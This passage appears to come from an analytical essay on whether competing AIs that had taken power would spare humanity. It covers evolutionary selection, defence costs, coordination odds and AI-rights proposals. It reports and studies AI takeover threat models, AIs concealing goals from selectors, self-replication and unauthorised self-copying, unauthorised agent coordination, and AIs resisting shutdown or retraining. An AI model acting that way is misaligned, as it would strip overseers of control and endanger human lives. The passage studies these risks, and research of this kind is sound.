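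The Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from a verbal argument, although evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models he could have used. The objection matters for sparing humans because Lewontin's three conditions don't specify the size of the handicap. In a population that meets all three, AIs that spare humans can have anywhere from 1% to 99.999996% of their rivals' holdings after 44 doublings.

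### Breeding and running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that they would therefore become selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, and breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. The result depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich regard AIs as domesticated because humans currently decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They add that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal just as people have bred dogs to fight.

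They consider whether a selfish AI would hide its motives from the people selecting it. They reply that an AI with such a plan would already be selfish, so the plan cannot explain how selfishness evolved. They know of no good reason to expect each generation to become slightly more selfish without the designers responding, as an evolutionary explanation would require.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that the result could be very dangerous if AIs copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources. They call this "going feral."

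In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in PNAS that AIs capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, in which selection arises without human control. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they call for controls on replication and for selection pressures against deception. Boudry welcomed the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but he thinks the feral scenario is further away than they suggest.

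Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can also go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible.

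Much of this dispute concerns the period before a takeover. Once misaligned AIs take power, humans no longer control which ones reproduce, so the comparison with dog breeding offers little reassurance. But Boudry and Friederich also argue that AIs that escaped human control might plan their own evolution, choosing which traits to keep and which to remove. Selection would then not be blind, even with no human involved.

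### Whether AIs could protect their values

An AI that planned its successors would have to prevent them from abandoning its commitment to humans. The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, separates this problem from selection. If p is the payers' share of the population and u is the fraction of their successors that lose the commitment in each generation, then for small s and u the change in their share is roughly

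−s × p(1 − p) − u × p

The first term is the effect of slower growth and the second is the effect of imperfect inheritance. If AIs that spare humans make up half the population, the growth handicap s is one billionth and the inheritance failure rate u is one millionth, then imperfect inheritance removes these AIs 2,000 times faster than selection does. An AI with such a small handicap should therefore worry more about whether its successors will spare humans than about its rivals' faster growth.

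If the successors are plain copies, the commitment is easy to preserve. Boudry and Friederich report that DNA replication makes about one error per 100,000 letters before correction, and that the final rate in plants, animals and fungi is generally no more than one in ten billion. At one in ten billion, copying the roughly three billion letters of the human genome would produce an error about one time in three. An AI could copy itself much more reliably by attaching a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and discarding any copy whose checksum did not match. A 256-bit checksum would miss a random error about once in 10⁷⁷ cases.

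But exact copying only stops an AI that spares humans from having descendants that don't. It does nothing about existing AIs that don't spare humans, which could copy themselves just as exactly. It would protect humans fully only if every AI had started out sparing them, or if a singleton prevented other types from appearing, as Bostrom has proposed.

As its rivals improved, an AI committed to sparing humans would also have to design better successors instead of copying itself unchanged. Then u would depend on how well it could identify a new AI's goals. Müller and colleagues' point about breeding applies to AIs as well as to humans. To be 95% confident from behaviour alone that fewer than one successor in a million would drop the commitment, an AI would need about three million independent tests without a failure. A successor that concealed its goals might pass all of them. An AI that understood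 its successors' inner workings could rely less on such tests, but nobody knows how far that understanding could go.

Such checks take time, and the delay could easily slow the AI's growth more than the resources it uses on humans. If checking made each doubling take 1% longer, the AI would be only 74% of its rival's size by the time the rival had doubled 44 times. But AIs that don't spare humans also have goals to protect and would need most of the same checks. An AI that spares humans would be at a disadvantage only because of the extra work of preserving its concern for them.

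If an AI could change its abilities without changing its goals, it could protect its values from most of the competition. An AI that spares humans could adopt every improvement its rivals made and continue to do so. Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection weakens when designs spread freely between lineages, because a useful trait no longer stays with the type that first had it. AIs that spare humans would then be like the others in every other way, and their handicap, s, would come only from the resources they use to spare humans.

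An AI that sets aside resources for humans would still have some disadvantage. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) treats inherent disadvantages of this kind as the hardest version of the problem. The extreme competitor in this debate is the "locust", an agent that values expansion and consumption for their own sake. An AI that supports humans can copy a locust's factories and weapons, but it must keep setting aside resources for humans. How much this matters depends on the handicap s and the number of generations. Shielded values could survive 44 doublings almost untouched and still lose in a full world that lasted for billions of years.

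### Experiments with language models under competition

Researchers have begun to test how competition affects language models, though only in much simpler settings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, political campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

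A third model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. As each person, it compared two messages at a time, gave that person's thoughts and chose a winner. El and Zou then trained the competing models on the messages most of the audience preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm before and after training.

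The table gives some of the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain in win rate | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
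| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used populist language more often in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which became less common.

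The abstract makes the trade-off in sales look worse than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the larger sales gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

The results also do not show that deception won over the audience. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% while its win rate barely changed. In that case, dishonesty may have been a side effect of training and given the model no competitive advantage.

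El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. If each win produced one copy of the winning model, the untrained model would have a handicap (s) of about 22% and would fall to half as many copies as its rival in about three rounds. Competition between AIs can therefore involve handicaps far larger than a billionth. But this one reflects everything the model learned in training, only a small part of which was dishonesty.

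The experiment is still far from a test of selection among AIs that spare humans. El and Zou chose what to reward and trained the models themselves, as a breeder would. The models did not earn resources or use them to make copies, and the training made a single pass through the data instead of running for many generations. El and Zou also measured dishonesty towards an audience, not refusal to give up resources for someone else's survival. The results do support a narrower part of Hendrycks's case, that selecting for success can change traits nobody meant to select.

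The replication experiments that Müller and colleagues cite are incomplete in a different way, because AIs that copy themselves are not necessarily competing over many generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible way to judge when an AI deployment has become capable enough of evolving to need controls. A direct test of the argument about humans would have to let AIs pay for their own copies out of their earnings, give some of them a costly commitment to protect a third party, and measure how the share of those AIs changed over many generations. It would also have to compare a fixed cost with one that grew with the AI, since the two can lead to opposite results.

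## Restraint by one AI when others can take what it leaves

If an AI leaves the Earth alone and accepts what it loses to faster rivals, another AI can still build there, and the people die anyway. To keep them alive, the first AI also has to stop its rivals. Defending humans this way may take far more resources than the AI gives up by leaving the Earth alone.

One AI's restraint would do little to delay the buildup of waste heat. Suppose five AIs of equal size double their industry on Earth every year. They would reach the limit for biodiversity, about 500 times today's energy use, when each used 100 times as much energy as humanity does now. If one of them kept its industry off Earth, the other four would reach the limit about four months later. If only one AI kept its industry on Earth, the delay would be about two years and four months.

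Most of the AIs might not want to expand quickly. Greenblatt notes in Redwood Research's post on takeover deaths that some might dislike change. But if even a few want fast industrial growth, it will happen unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight the ones that are expanding.

### What it costs to defend humans

An AI that guards humans can deter a rival by making an attack cost more than the rival would gain. Let v be what the rival would gain by taking the place where humans live, and let a be the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each unit of the guard's spending. To deter the rival, the guard has to spend at least

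D = v / a

The formula doesn't include how much the guard values the place. Once the AIs own many star systems, the Earth might be worth a billionth of a rival's holdings. If attack and defence take equal resources, a guard as large as the rival could protect the Earth with about a billionth of its own. But early in the expansion, nearly all the mines, factories and power plants are on Earth. If taking the planet were worth half of everything the rival owned, the guard would have to use half of its own resources to defend it, or a twentieth if defence took a tenth of the resources that attack did. An AI with only a faint wish to spare humans could justify defending the Earth late in the expansion but not early on.

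In a real war the threshold would be less sharp, because under the contest function even a weaker attacker has some chance of winning. Several AIs might also attack together, and the guard would then have to spend more than their combined gain.

Human governments have faced a similar problem. McGuire's *Economics of Strategic Defense and the Global Public Good* (2004) sets four tests for a strategic defence system. It must be technically feasible, it must be politically feasible, it must not upset the mutual deterrence that prevents war, and it must not be so expensive that an adversary can cheaply overwhelm it. McGuire writes that past proposals failed all four, though a system that served every country might now pass. An AI guarding humans might have trouble with the deterrence test. If it made its territory invulnerable, its rivals could no longer retaliate against it, and they might attack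 before it finished.

The resources needed to protect people also depend on which AI controls the land where they live. An AI that cares about them can defend land it already controls from prepared positions. If an indifferent AI controls the land, the AI that cares has to conquer it or get the people out, and any advantage of defence then goes to the indifferent AI. Rivals with machines on Mercury and the asteroids would have less reason to fight over the Earth, so v would probably fall as the AIs spread out.

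Guarding people might add little to the defences an AI needs anyway. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that several superintelligent "AI police" for every human would use little energy compared with the human bodies themselves, because they would only be further copies of security systems found everywhere in an AI society. Those police are meant to stop humans from causing trouble, which is much easier than stopping another AI. But an AI with rivals has to protect its own factories anyway, and it could put shelters inside the same defences, although the people in them would then be living next to military targets.

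Earth's open surface is much harder to defend than a set of shelters. If a guard stopped 99% of attacks, and any that got through would wreck the climate, the climate would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attacks. Stored brain scans are easier to protect because the AI can copy them. With ten copies in different places, each with a 50% chance of being destroyed, at least one would survive 99.9% of the time. Shelters fall in between, since losing one kills the people inside but leaves the others intact.

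### How the number of AIs changes the odds

Suppose five AIs each have an independent 30% chance of caring enough about humans to act. If one AI that cares can protect humanity by itself, the chance of survival is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five have to hold back, the chance is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A single ruling AI with the same chance of caring would spare humanity 30% of the time, so having several AIs instead of one could either greatly improve humanity's chance of survival or reduce it to almost zero.

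Economists call these two cases best-shot and weakest-link. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) used the terms for public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. The group gets the largest amount that any member provides under the best-shot rule, and the smallest under the weakest-link rule, as when each member is responsible for one link of a chain.

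Shelters and stored scans are close to the best-shot case, provided that one AI has the resources to defend them. Keeping the Earth's surface liveable is closer to the weakest-link case. The match isn't exact, because waste heat from different AIs adds up, but when industry doubles every year, a single AI that ignores the limit can soon exceed it alone.

The AIs might instead divide humanity among themselves. If each of the five controlled a fifth of the population and could protect only those people, 30% of humanity would survive on average, the same as under a single ruler. But the chance that everyone died would fall from 70% to 17%.

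These figures assume that every AI that cares about sparing humans helps protect them. When one protector is enough, each may leave the job to another. Hirshleifer found that groups tend to provide too little of a public good, and that the shortfall is worse under the best-shot rule and milder under the weakest-link rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction with participants who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

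A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose k AIs each value human survival at V, protecting humans costs c, and they must decide at the same time without communicating. An AI is indifferent between paying and waiting when the chance that none of the others pays equals c/V. If they all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody pays is

(c/V)^(k/(k − 1))

An AI that knows it is the only one that cares about humans will always protect them if the value it places on their survival (V) exceeds what it gives up to protect them (c). If V is twice c, two AIs that care will each leave the protection to the other a quarter of the time, and five will all leave it to the others 42% of the time. Averaged over the possible numbers of AIs that care, this free riding lowers the chance that humans survive from 83% to about 70%. If V is a hundred times c, the chance hardly falls.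 Free riding is therefore a serious danger only when c is large relative to V, and even then AIs that could talk to each other might avoid it.

When every AI has to hold back for humans to survive, an AI can't leave restraint to the others, but it may decide that its own restraint is pointless. In the example, the chance that the other four all hold back is 0.81%, so restraint is worthwhile only for an AI that values human survival at more than 123 times what it loses by holding back. If the other AIs that care about human survival reason the same way, they may give up too.

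Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule helped explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. But the members of such a community all want it to survive, and an AI that was indifferent to human survival wouldn't hold back, however much depended on its restraint.

### Whether AIs would care together or not at all

The five AIs' motives may not be independent. If one company trained them all on similar data with the same methods, they might all care about humans or all be indifferent. Five AIs from two companies might behave more like two AIs than five. The table assumes that AIs with the same origin always share a motive and each origin has a 30% chance of producing AIs that care.

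| Independent origins | At least one AI cares | All the AIs care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

Similar training therefore makes humans less likely to find a protector, but makes it more likely that every AI will hold back. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of advanced AIs, argues that whether a group is more dangerous than an equally intelligent single AI depends mainly on how developers train its members. For example, developers might have to choose between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies together so they learn to cooperate on a larger scale.

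In the discussion under the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He gave one figure for the AIs as a group and did not say how much their motives might differ. He also thinks that outsiders, such as aliens the AIs meet later, might reward them for sparing people. Such a reward would be open to every AI, so it would tend to move them all toward sparing people. Greenblatt accepts that the two reasons are linked. If he thought humans would not, on reflection, care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both the AIs and the outsiders.

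One contributor to an online forum argued that having more AIs with somewhat independent chances of caring about humanity would help, other things being equal. The contributor doubted they would be equal, because any additional AI might destroy humanity or defeat the AIs that cared, coordination would be harder among more AIs, and a race to release them would leave less time to make the leading ones safe.

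The example of the five AIs gives some idea of how large those drawbacks would have to be. If one protector is enough, five AIs that each have more than about a 7% chance of caring offer better odds than a single AI with a 30% chance. That is a wide margin, but it disappears if some AIs want people dead and nobody can stop them. Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of caring, a 5% chance of being such a killer and a 65% chance of being indifferent. Humans survive if at least one AI cares and none is a killer:

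chance of survival = 0.95ⁿ − 0.65ⁿ

The chance of having at least one protector and no killer is 30% with one AI and rises to 66% with six. It then falls to 59% with ten and 36% with twenty, because by then each extra AI raises the chance of a killer more than the chance of a protector.

An AI could be a killer in this sense without hating humans. Greenblatt argues that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one would gain from causing mass deaths, for instance through a pandemic. A commenter replied that the power of the leading AI matters much more than the number of AIs, since almost any misaligned AI that still had to worry about humans would benefit from killing them. If so, even one such AI would be a grave danger, and adding more would make less difference.

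### The argument that competing AIs would be safer

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that humans would be safer under several competing AIs than under one. Wu compares the two situations in a best, a worst and an intermediate case. In the best case, all the AIs want to help people, and if one misunderstands what people want, the others can correct it. In the intermediate case, humans join the AIs that support them against those that don't.

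In the worst case, the AIs first enslave people and then stop needing them. Wu thinks complete extermination would still be far less likely with several AIs than with one. One AI might step in to prevent it if it thought human extinction would benefit its opponents more than itself. Each AI might also focus on fighting its rivals first, which would give humans time to recover and secretly build strength. Wu cites a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight, and a fisherman profits.

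An AI with no concern for humans might still help defend them by interfering with a rival. If the rival wanted the Earth's surface for its factories, other AIs might keep it out for their own reasons, and an AI that cared about humans would have to provide only part of the defence. But this works only when killing humans would help one side more than another. If every AI expected to gain from building on Earth, none would have a reason to object. Interference also does little to prevent waste heat, which could kill people even if no AI tried to exterminate them.

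Wu defines multi-AI competition as a situation in which no AI can destroy or control another, and assumes that it lasts for a significant time. This rules out wars of conquest, in which humans may be in the greatest danger.

### Harm from the fighting itself

A war between AIs could kill people even if it had nothing to do with them, because they depend on farms, power grids and supply routes that the AIs might destroy or take for their own use. In an even contest with an m of 20, an AI that made itself 10% stronger by taking electricity from cities would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 87%.

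Weak AIs might kill people deliberately. Christiano suggests in his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that they could threaten humans to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or that they might find no way other than killing to be sure humans were harmless. Redwood Research estimates that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful, because they would find it harder to take over reliably without killing.

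Rivals could make an early attack more attractive. A commenter under the Redwood Research post argued that if another AI might move first, every misaligned AI would have a reason to seize power as soon as possible, even with a risky plan. The commenter was particularly worried that an AI might provoke a nuclear war between human governments. In reply to a similar worry, Greenblatt said that an AI can often do better by gaining control gradually, since mass killing might bring a stronger response. But an AI that feared being overtaken might not have time for a gradual approach.

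An AI might also threaten humans to influence another AI that valued them. Greenblatt mentions threats as one reason an AI might actively harm people, and thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He considers active motives to kill people unlikely overall, and gives them about an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

An AI with only a faint wish to spare humans would be a poor target for threats to harm them. If it would give up at most a billionth of its resources for them, nobody could extort more than that from it, and the threat might not be worth making. An AI willing to give up a tenth would be a much better target. A stronger wish to spare humans makes an AI more willing to spend resources defending them, but it also makes them more valuable as hostages. The AI could discourage threats by refusing ever to give in, if its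 rivals believed it would let the hostages die.

### Whether humans would fight back

John Clark Levin, who writes about the future of AI, objected in 2026 to the idea that industrial expansion might kill much of humanity almost by accident. He argues that people would fight desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and would either defeat the AI before its advantage became decisive or give it a reason to exterminate them. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and leaves the rest alive.

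Levin also argues that societies tend to hold out until their defences fail and then collapse. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until they run out of capacity, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it causes extinction or keeps only a tiny remnant alive, as if in a zoo. If AIs do take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of about 50%. These numbers are consistent only if AIs fail to take over, or never try to, in nearly all the outcomes where fewer than 1% of people die. His argument therefore gives little reassurance about what happens once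 misaligned AIs are in power.

Levin's case is strongest when applied to a single AI. He thinks that for such an AI to kill billions and spare the rest, it would have to care enough to choose a less efficient, non-lethal way of disempowering people, but too little to mind killing billions as a side effect. Several AIs could produce the same result without any of them having that odd mixture of motives. In the example where each of five AIs controls a fifth of humanity, there is an 83% chance that some people survive and others die. This arrangement could still break down if people protected by one AI attacked another, because the second AI might hold the first responsible and go to war with it.

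Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its interests carefully. He notes that when today's AIs defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona, and he thinks a superintelligence might likewise kill everyone at great loss and risk to itself. Defences that merely made an attack unprofitable would not deter an AI in that state. A guard would have to be strong enough to defeat it, which could require spending far more than v/a.

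## Agreements that share the cost among AIs

When one AI alone holds back to spare people, it loses ground to its rivals, and those people may die anyway. If all the AIs held back together, neither would happen. The race and the contest function both depend on the ratios between the AIs' resources, which stay the same when every AI gives up the same fraction of what it owns.

Suppose ten AIs each own a tenth of everything, and sparing humans would take a billionth of all their resources. If they share the loss equally, each gives up a billionth of its own holdings. But if only one of them cares about humans, the other nine have no reason to accept even a tiny loss, so the tenth has to compensate them. This takes nine billionths of its holdings, and its own share of the loss brings the total to ten billionths.

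If sparing humans takes a fraction C of all resources, and the only AI that cares owns a fraction f of them, that AI gives up C/f of its holdings. If C is one billionth, an AI that owns half of all resources would give up two billionths of its holdings, and one that owns a thousandth would give up a millionth.

If the AI acted alone, a month's delay against nine equal rivals would reduce its expected share by about 5%, assuming annual doubling. That is five million times the reduction under the agreement. If the ten then fought a war with an m of 20, the delay would reduce its chance of winning by two thirds. The payments under the agreement would also leave it slightly smaller than the others, but this would reduce its chance of winning by only about one part in 5.6 million.

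An agreement to spare humans might require resources equal to ten billionths of one AI's holdings. Ten AIs with equal holdings, each willing to give up at most a billionth, could just cover that together, but none of them would cover it alone.

The amount given up to spare humans also depends on how patient the other AIs are. If one of the nine were so impatient that it counted a month's delay as a loss of one part in a million, compensating it would raise the total about a hundredfold, to roughly a millionth.

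The nine might also ask for more than they lost. If each of them could block the agreement, and they knew that the tenth would give up a thousandth of its holdings for humans, they could try to extract nearly all of that thousandth, which is 100,000 times what compensation requires. The tenth could refuse, but it would have to be prepared to let people die if the others held out.

### Making the deal hold

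Each AI would need to know that the others were keeping to the limits. Heavy industry on the Earth's surface would be hard to hide because of its heat, but an AI might build underground, or build faster than it reported. If industry doubled every week, an AI that cheated for a day before anyone noticed would be about 10% larger than it should be. At an m of 20, it would then have an 88% chance of winning against one equal rival, but practically no chance against nine such rivals fighting together.

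A penalty could deter cheating even if inspectors missed some of it. Suppose they catch cheating with probability q, and an AI that they catch has to return what it gained and pay a fine. If cheating would add a fraction g to its holdings, the AI gains nothing on average when the fine is at least

g(1 − q)/q

An AI that could gain 10% by cheating would have to face a fine of 10% of its holdings if inspectors caught half of all cheating, but only 0.1% if they caught 99%.

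A fine works only if someone can collect it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach would not be around to sue. Two evenly matched AIs would have the same problem. A group of ten would have it only if one AI could gain enough by cheating to defeat the other nine, or if the nine could not agree to act against it.

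AIs might have better ways than threats to commit themselves to an agreement. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trusted to represent them. If that third AI enforced their agreement, the AIs could amount to a singleton.

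The agreement would also have to cover AIs that didn't exist when the others signed it. If each new AI had a 1% chance of escaping its terms, the chance that none had escaped after 200 new AIs would be 13%. An online commenter on *AI Rights for Human Safety* thought a balance among AIs would require someone to notice and stop every attempt at expansion, wherever there was energy to use, including underground and in other star systems. An AI that escaped the agreement might be too small to win a war but, after some weeks of doubling, large enough to ruin the Earth's climate.

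It might be unclear which AI had signed the agreement. The legal article *How to Count AIs* notes that AIs can copy, split and merge at will, which makes it hard to identify the one responsible for a harm. If the agreement paid each AI the same amount, an AI could collect ten payments by splitting into ten. Paying in proportion to resources would remove that incentive, and making every copy liable for the others would discourage an AI from splitting to escape its promises.

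When several AIs care about humans, each would like the others to give up the resources needed to spare them. If three of the ten cared and split the burden, each would give up 3.3 billionths of its holdings. If one of the three pretended not to care, the other two would give up five billionths each, and part of that would compensate the pretender.

The three could avoid this by each promising to pay only if the other two did. None of them could then leave the others to pay, because dropping out would end the agreement. But the promises have to be believable. If two of them could afford to save humans without the third, and would rather do that than let humans die, the third might expect them to pay even if it dropped out.

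If AIs could inspect each other's minds, an AI could not hide its concern for humans. The indifferent AIs would also see how much the caring ones were willing to give up to spare humans, and so how much they could demand. Transparency might therefore make an agreement easier to enforce but require the caring AIs to give up more, unless the AIs settled on a rule, such as exact compensation, before inspecting each other.

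### What existing agents have shown

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorisation. This does not show that AIs with conflicting goals would keep an agreement when they would gain more by breaking it, or that they would make sacrifices for anyone outside their group.

Experiments with public goods games test enforcement more directly. In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play such a game over many rounds, in which they could spend their own resources to reward cooperation or punish cheating. Some models kept cooperation high, while in others it rose and fell or gradually declined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, cooperated less than some ordinary models.

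That result is a reason not to assume that more capable AIs will automatically share costs. But the players were much less capable than the AIs in this debate, and they could not read each other's minds or write enforceable contracts. An experiment closer to the ten-AI example would give one player a reason to protect an outsider, let it pay the others to help, and then give them all a chance to keep the money without helping.

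### Races that nobody wants, and races that somebody does

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates two problems that people often treat as one. One is competition that leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative. Both sides in an arms race might prefer smaller arsenals, and AIs racing to settle the universe might burn resources that all of them would rather keep. Because all the participants want such a race to end, they could agree to end it if they could make credible commitments. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help them make those commitments.

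He is less optimistic when one side's values are themselves an advantage. The strategy-stealing assumption is that an agent with any long-term goal can keep its share of power by copying its rivals' best strategy. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants happy people can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually use them. The assumption fails if one competitor is a locust, because its values themselves give it an advantage.

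Carlsmith imagines a locust that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wants to make paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would join an agreement against burning galaxies. The locust would refuse because it wants to burn them.

A race that kills humans doesn't fit neatly into either case. AIs that are indifferent to people don't regret the destruction of the Earth's surface, so they have no shared loss to avoid and would be slightly better off racing than holding back. An agreement benefits everyone only if an AI that cares about people offers the others something in return for holding back, so without at least one such AI, no amount of coordination would save anybody.

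The same offer might work on a locust if it cares about the total amount it eventually consumes. Leaving the Earth alone would reduce that total by about a billionth. If another AI of the same size offered it two billionths somewhere else, the locust would consume more overall, so it would have the same reason as any other AI to accept. The others could check its compliance in the same way.

Carlsmith's claim is much more convincing if the agreement would stop the locust from consuming things in general. No amount of resources could compensate for that, because the locust would not be allowed to consume them. An agreement to leave one planet alone would restrict the locust far less.

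The locust would also be harder to compensate if it cared about speed as well as quantity, as Carlsmith's locusts do. Suppose it counted each day of delay as a 1% loss. It would then lose 26% of what it valued in a month's delay, and an AI of equal size would have to hand over about 35% of its own holdings to make up for it. Handing over that much would also make the locust far stronger in any later war. The AI that cared about humans would do better to spare them without delaying the locust, for example by moving people into shelters on land the locust didn't need yet.

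Carlsmith concedes that the locust is an edge case, because he chose a rival that values exactly what others would want it to give up. The severity of the problem therefore depends partly on how many AIs would have such values and whether they would be impatient.

### Peace through law and trade

Humans would be more secure if they were parties to the agreement and could defend their own interests in it. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that competing AIs would usually do better by trading under a system of laws than by taking things by force. He notes that a billionaire has no strategic reason to rob a minimum-wage worker, because the worker poses no threat to the billionaire's power. AIs could likewise defeat humans easily but would have no strategic reason to do so, and humans could live on income from property even after their labour had lost its value.

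Barnett also argues that AIs would want secure property for themselves. If a society seized the wealth of everyone over 80, younger people would wonder who would be next. AIs would become obsolete too as better ones replaced them, so they might support rules that protected older and less productive members of society.

This argument could work even if the danger to the AIs was very small. Suppose an AI could increase its holdings by a billionth by seizing the Earth from humans, but doing so added a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that others would later seize everything it owned. The expected loss would be ten times the gain.

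Yudkowsky and Soares doubt there would be any such danger. They write that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer would rob other people. They argue that AIs could likewise respect each other's property while ignoring that of humans, and that each would know the others made the same distinction. If the AIs could inspect each other's minds, they wouldn't need to treat behaviour towards humans as evidence about anything else.

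Protecting all human property would also take far more than a billionth of the AIs' resources at first, because people will still own most of the land, mines and power plants when AIs begin to take over the economy. The AIs might avoid this by protecting only people's lives and a small amount of their property. In the same online exchange, Barnett's critics added that a group of AIs strong enough to take over could divide human property among themselves. Barnett replied that he saw no reason to expect a natural coalition of all AIs against all humans, though he was very worried about the damage a war between AIs might do.

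The economist Robin Hanson made a related case for shared law in 2009. He compared living among vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who respect property. Hanson thought people would be safest if the machines used the same law to keep peace with humans as they used among themselves, because the machines could not then easily weaken it for humans alone. The egg example challenges this reasoning, since human law has protected farmers from each other for centuries without protecting hens from farmers.

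Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want governments to grant AIs legal rights before any takeover. They model humans and misaligned AIs as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies would want to shut down or retrain an AI with the wrong goals, and the AI would want to prevent this. Each side would do better by attacking, no matter what the other side did, so both would attack and end up worse off than if they had stayed at peace.

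Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans might then trade computing power for a cancer treatment, and after billions of such trades, both sides would lose more by ending the relationship than they could gain from war. A right not to be shut down would not work, because AIs could not trust humans to keep honouring it.

Under these rights, the dilemma becomes a "stag hunt", a game in which both sides do best if both keep the peace, but a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Suppose lasting peace is worth 100 to each side, attacking is worth 20 whatever the other side does, and staying peaceful while the other attacks is worth nothing. Each side then does better by staying peaceful if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to do the same. If humans have so little to offer that peace is worth only 25 to an AI,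 the AI has to be more than 80% confident that they will stay peaceful.

Much therefore depends on how long humans have something to sell. In the discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib gives the example of an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than humans at everything. If it has a limited number of chips, it might use all of them to search for primes and pay people to maintain its servers. Trade depends on what each side gives up by doing a task, not on who does it better. Economists call this comparative advantage.

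A commenter replied that AIs could build more workers when they needed them, so humans would soon lose even this kind of advantage. Salib accepts that trade might eventually stop benefiting AIs. He adds that if covering the Earth in solar panels were by far the cheapest way for AIs to get energy, "we may be doomed." In that case, keeping the planet habitable would slow AIs down in a race.

Salib and Goldstein also warn that AIs that can easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might no longer have a reason to keep peace with humans. They would therefore deny AIs the right to reproduce. Once AIs had taken power, no human government could enforce this limit, so the proposal is mainly relevant to whether a takeover happens.

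One participant in the same discussion suggested that AIs might prefer humans to other AIs as partners, because an AI that helped exterminate humanity would then have to live among allies that had proved ruthless. This might deter AIs that couldn't see each other's intentions, but AIs that could inspect each other's minds would have less to fear.

### Whether humans would be inside the circle

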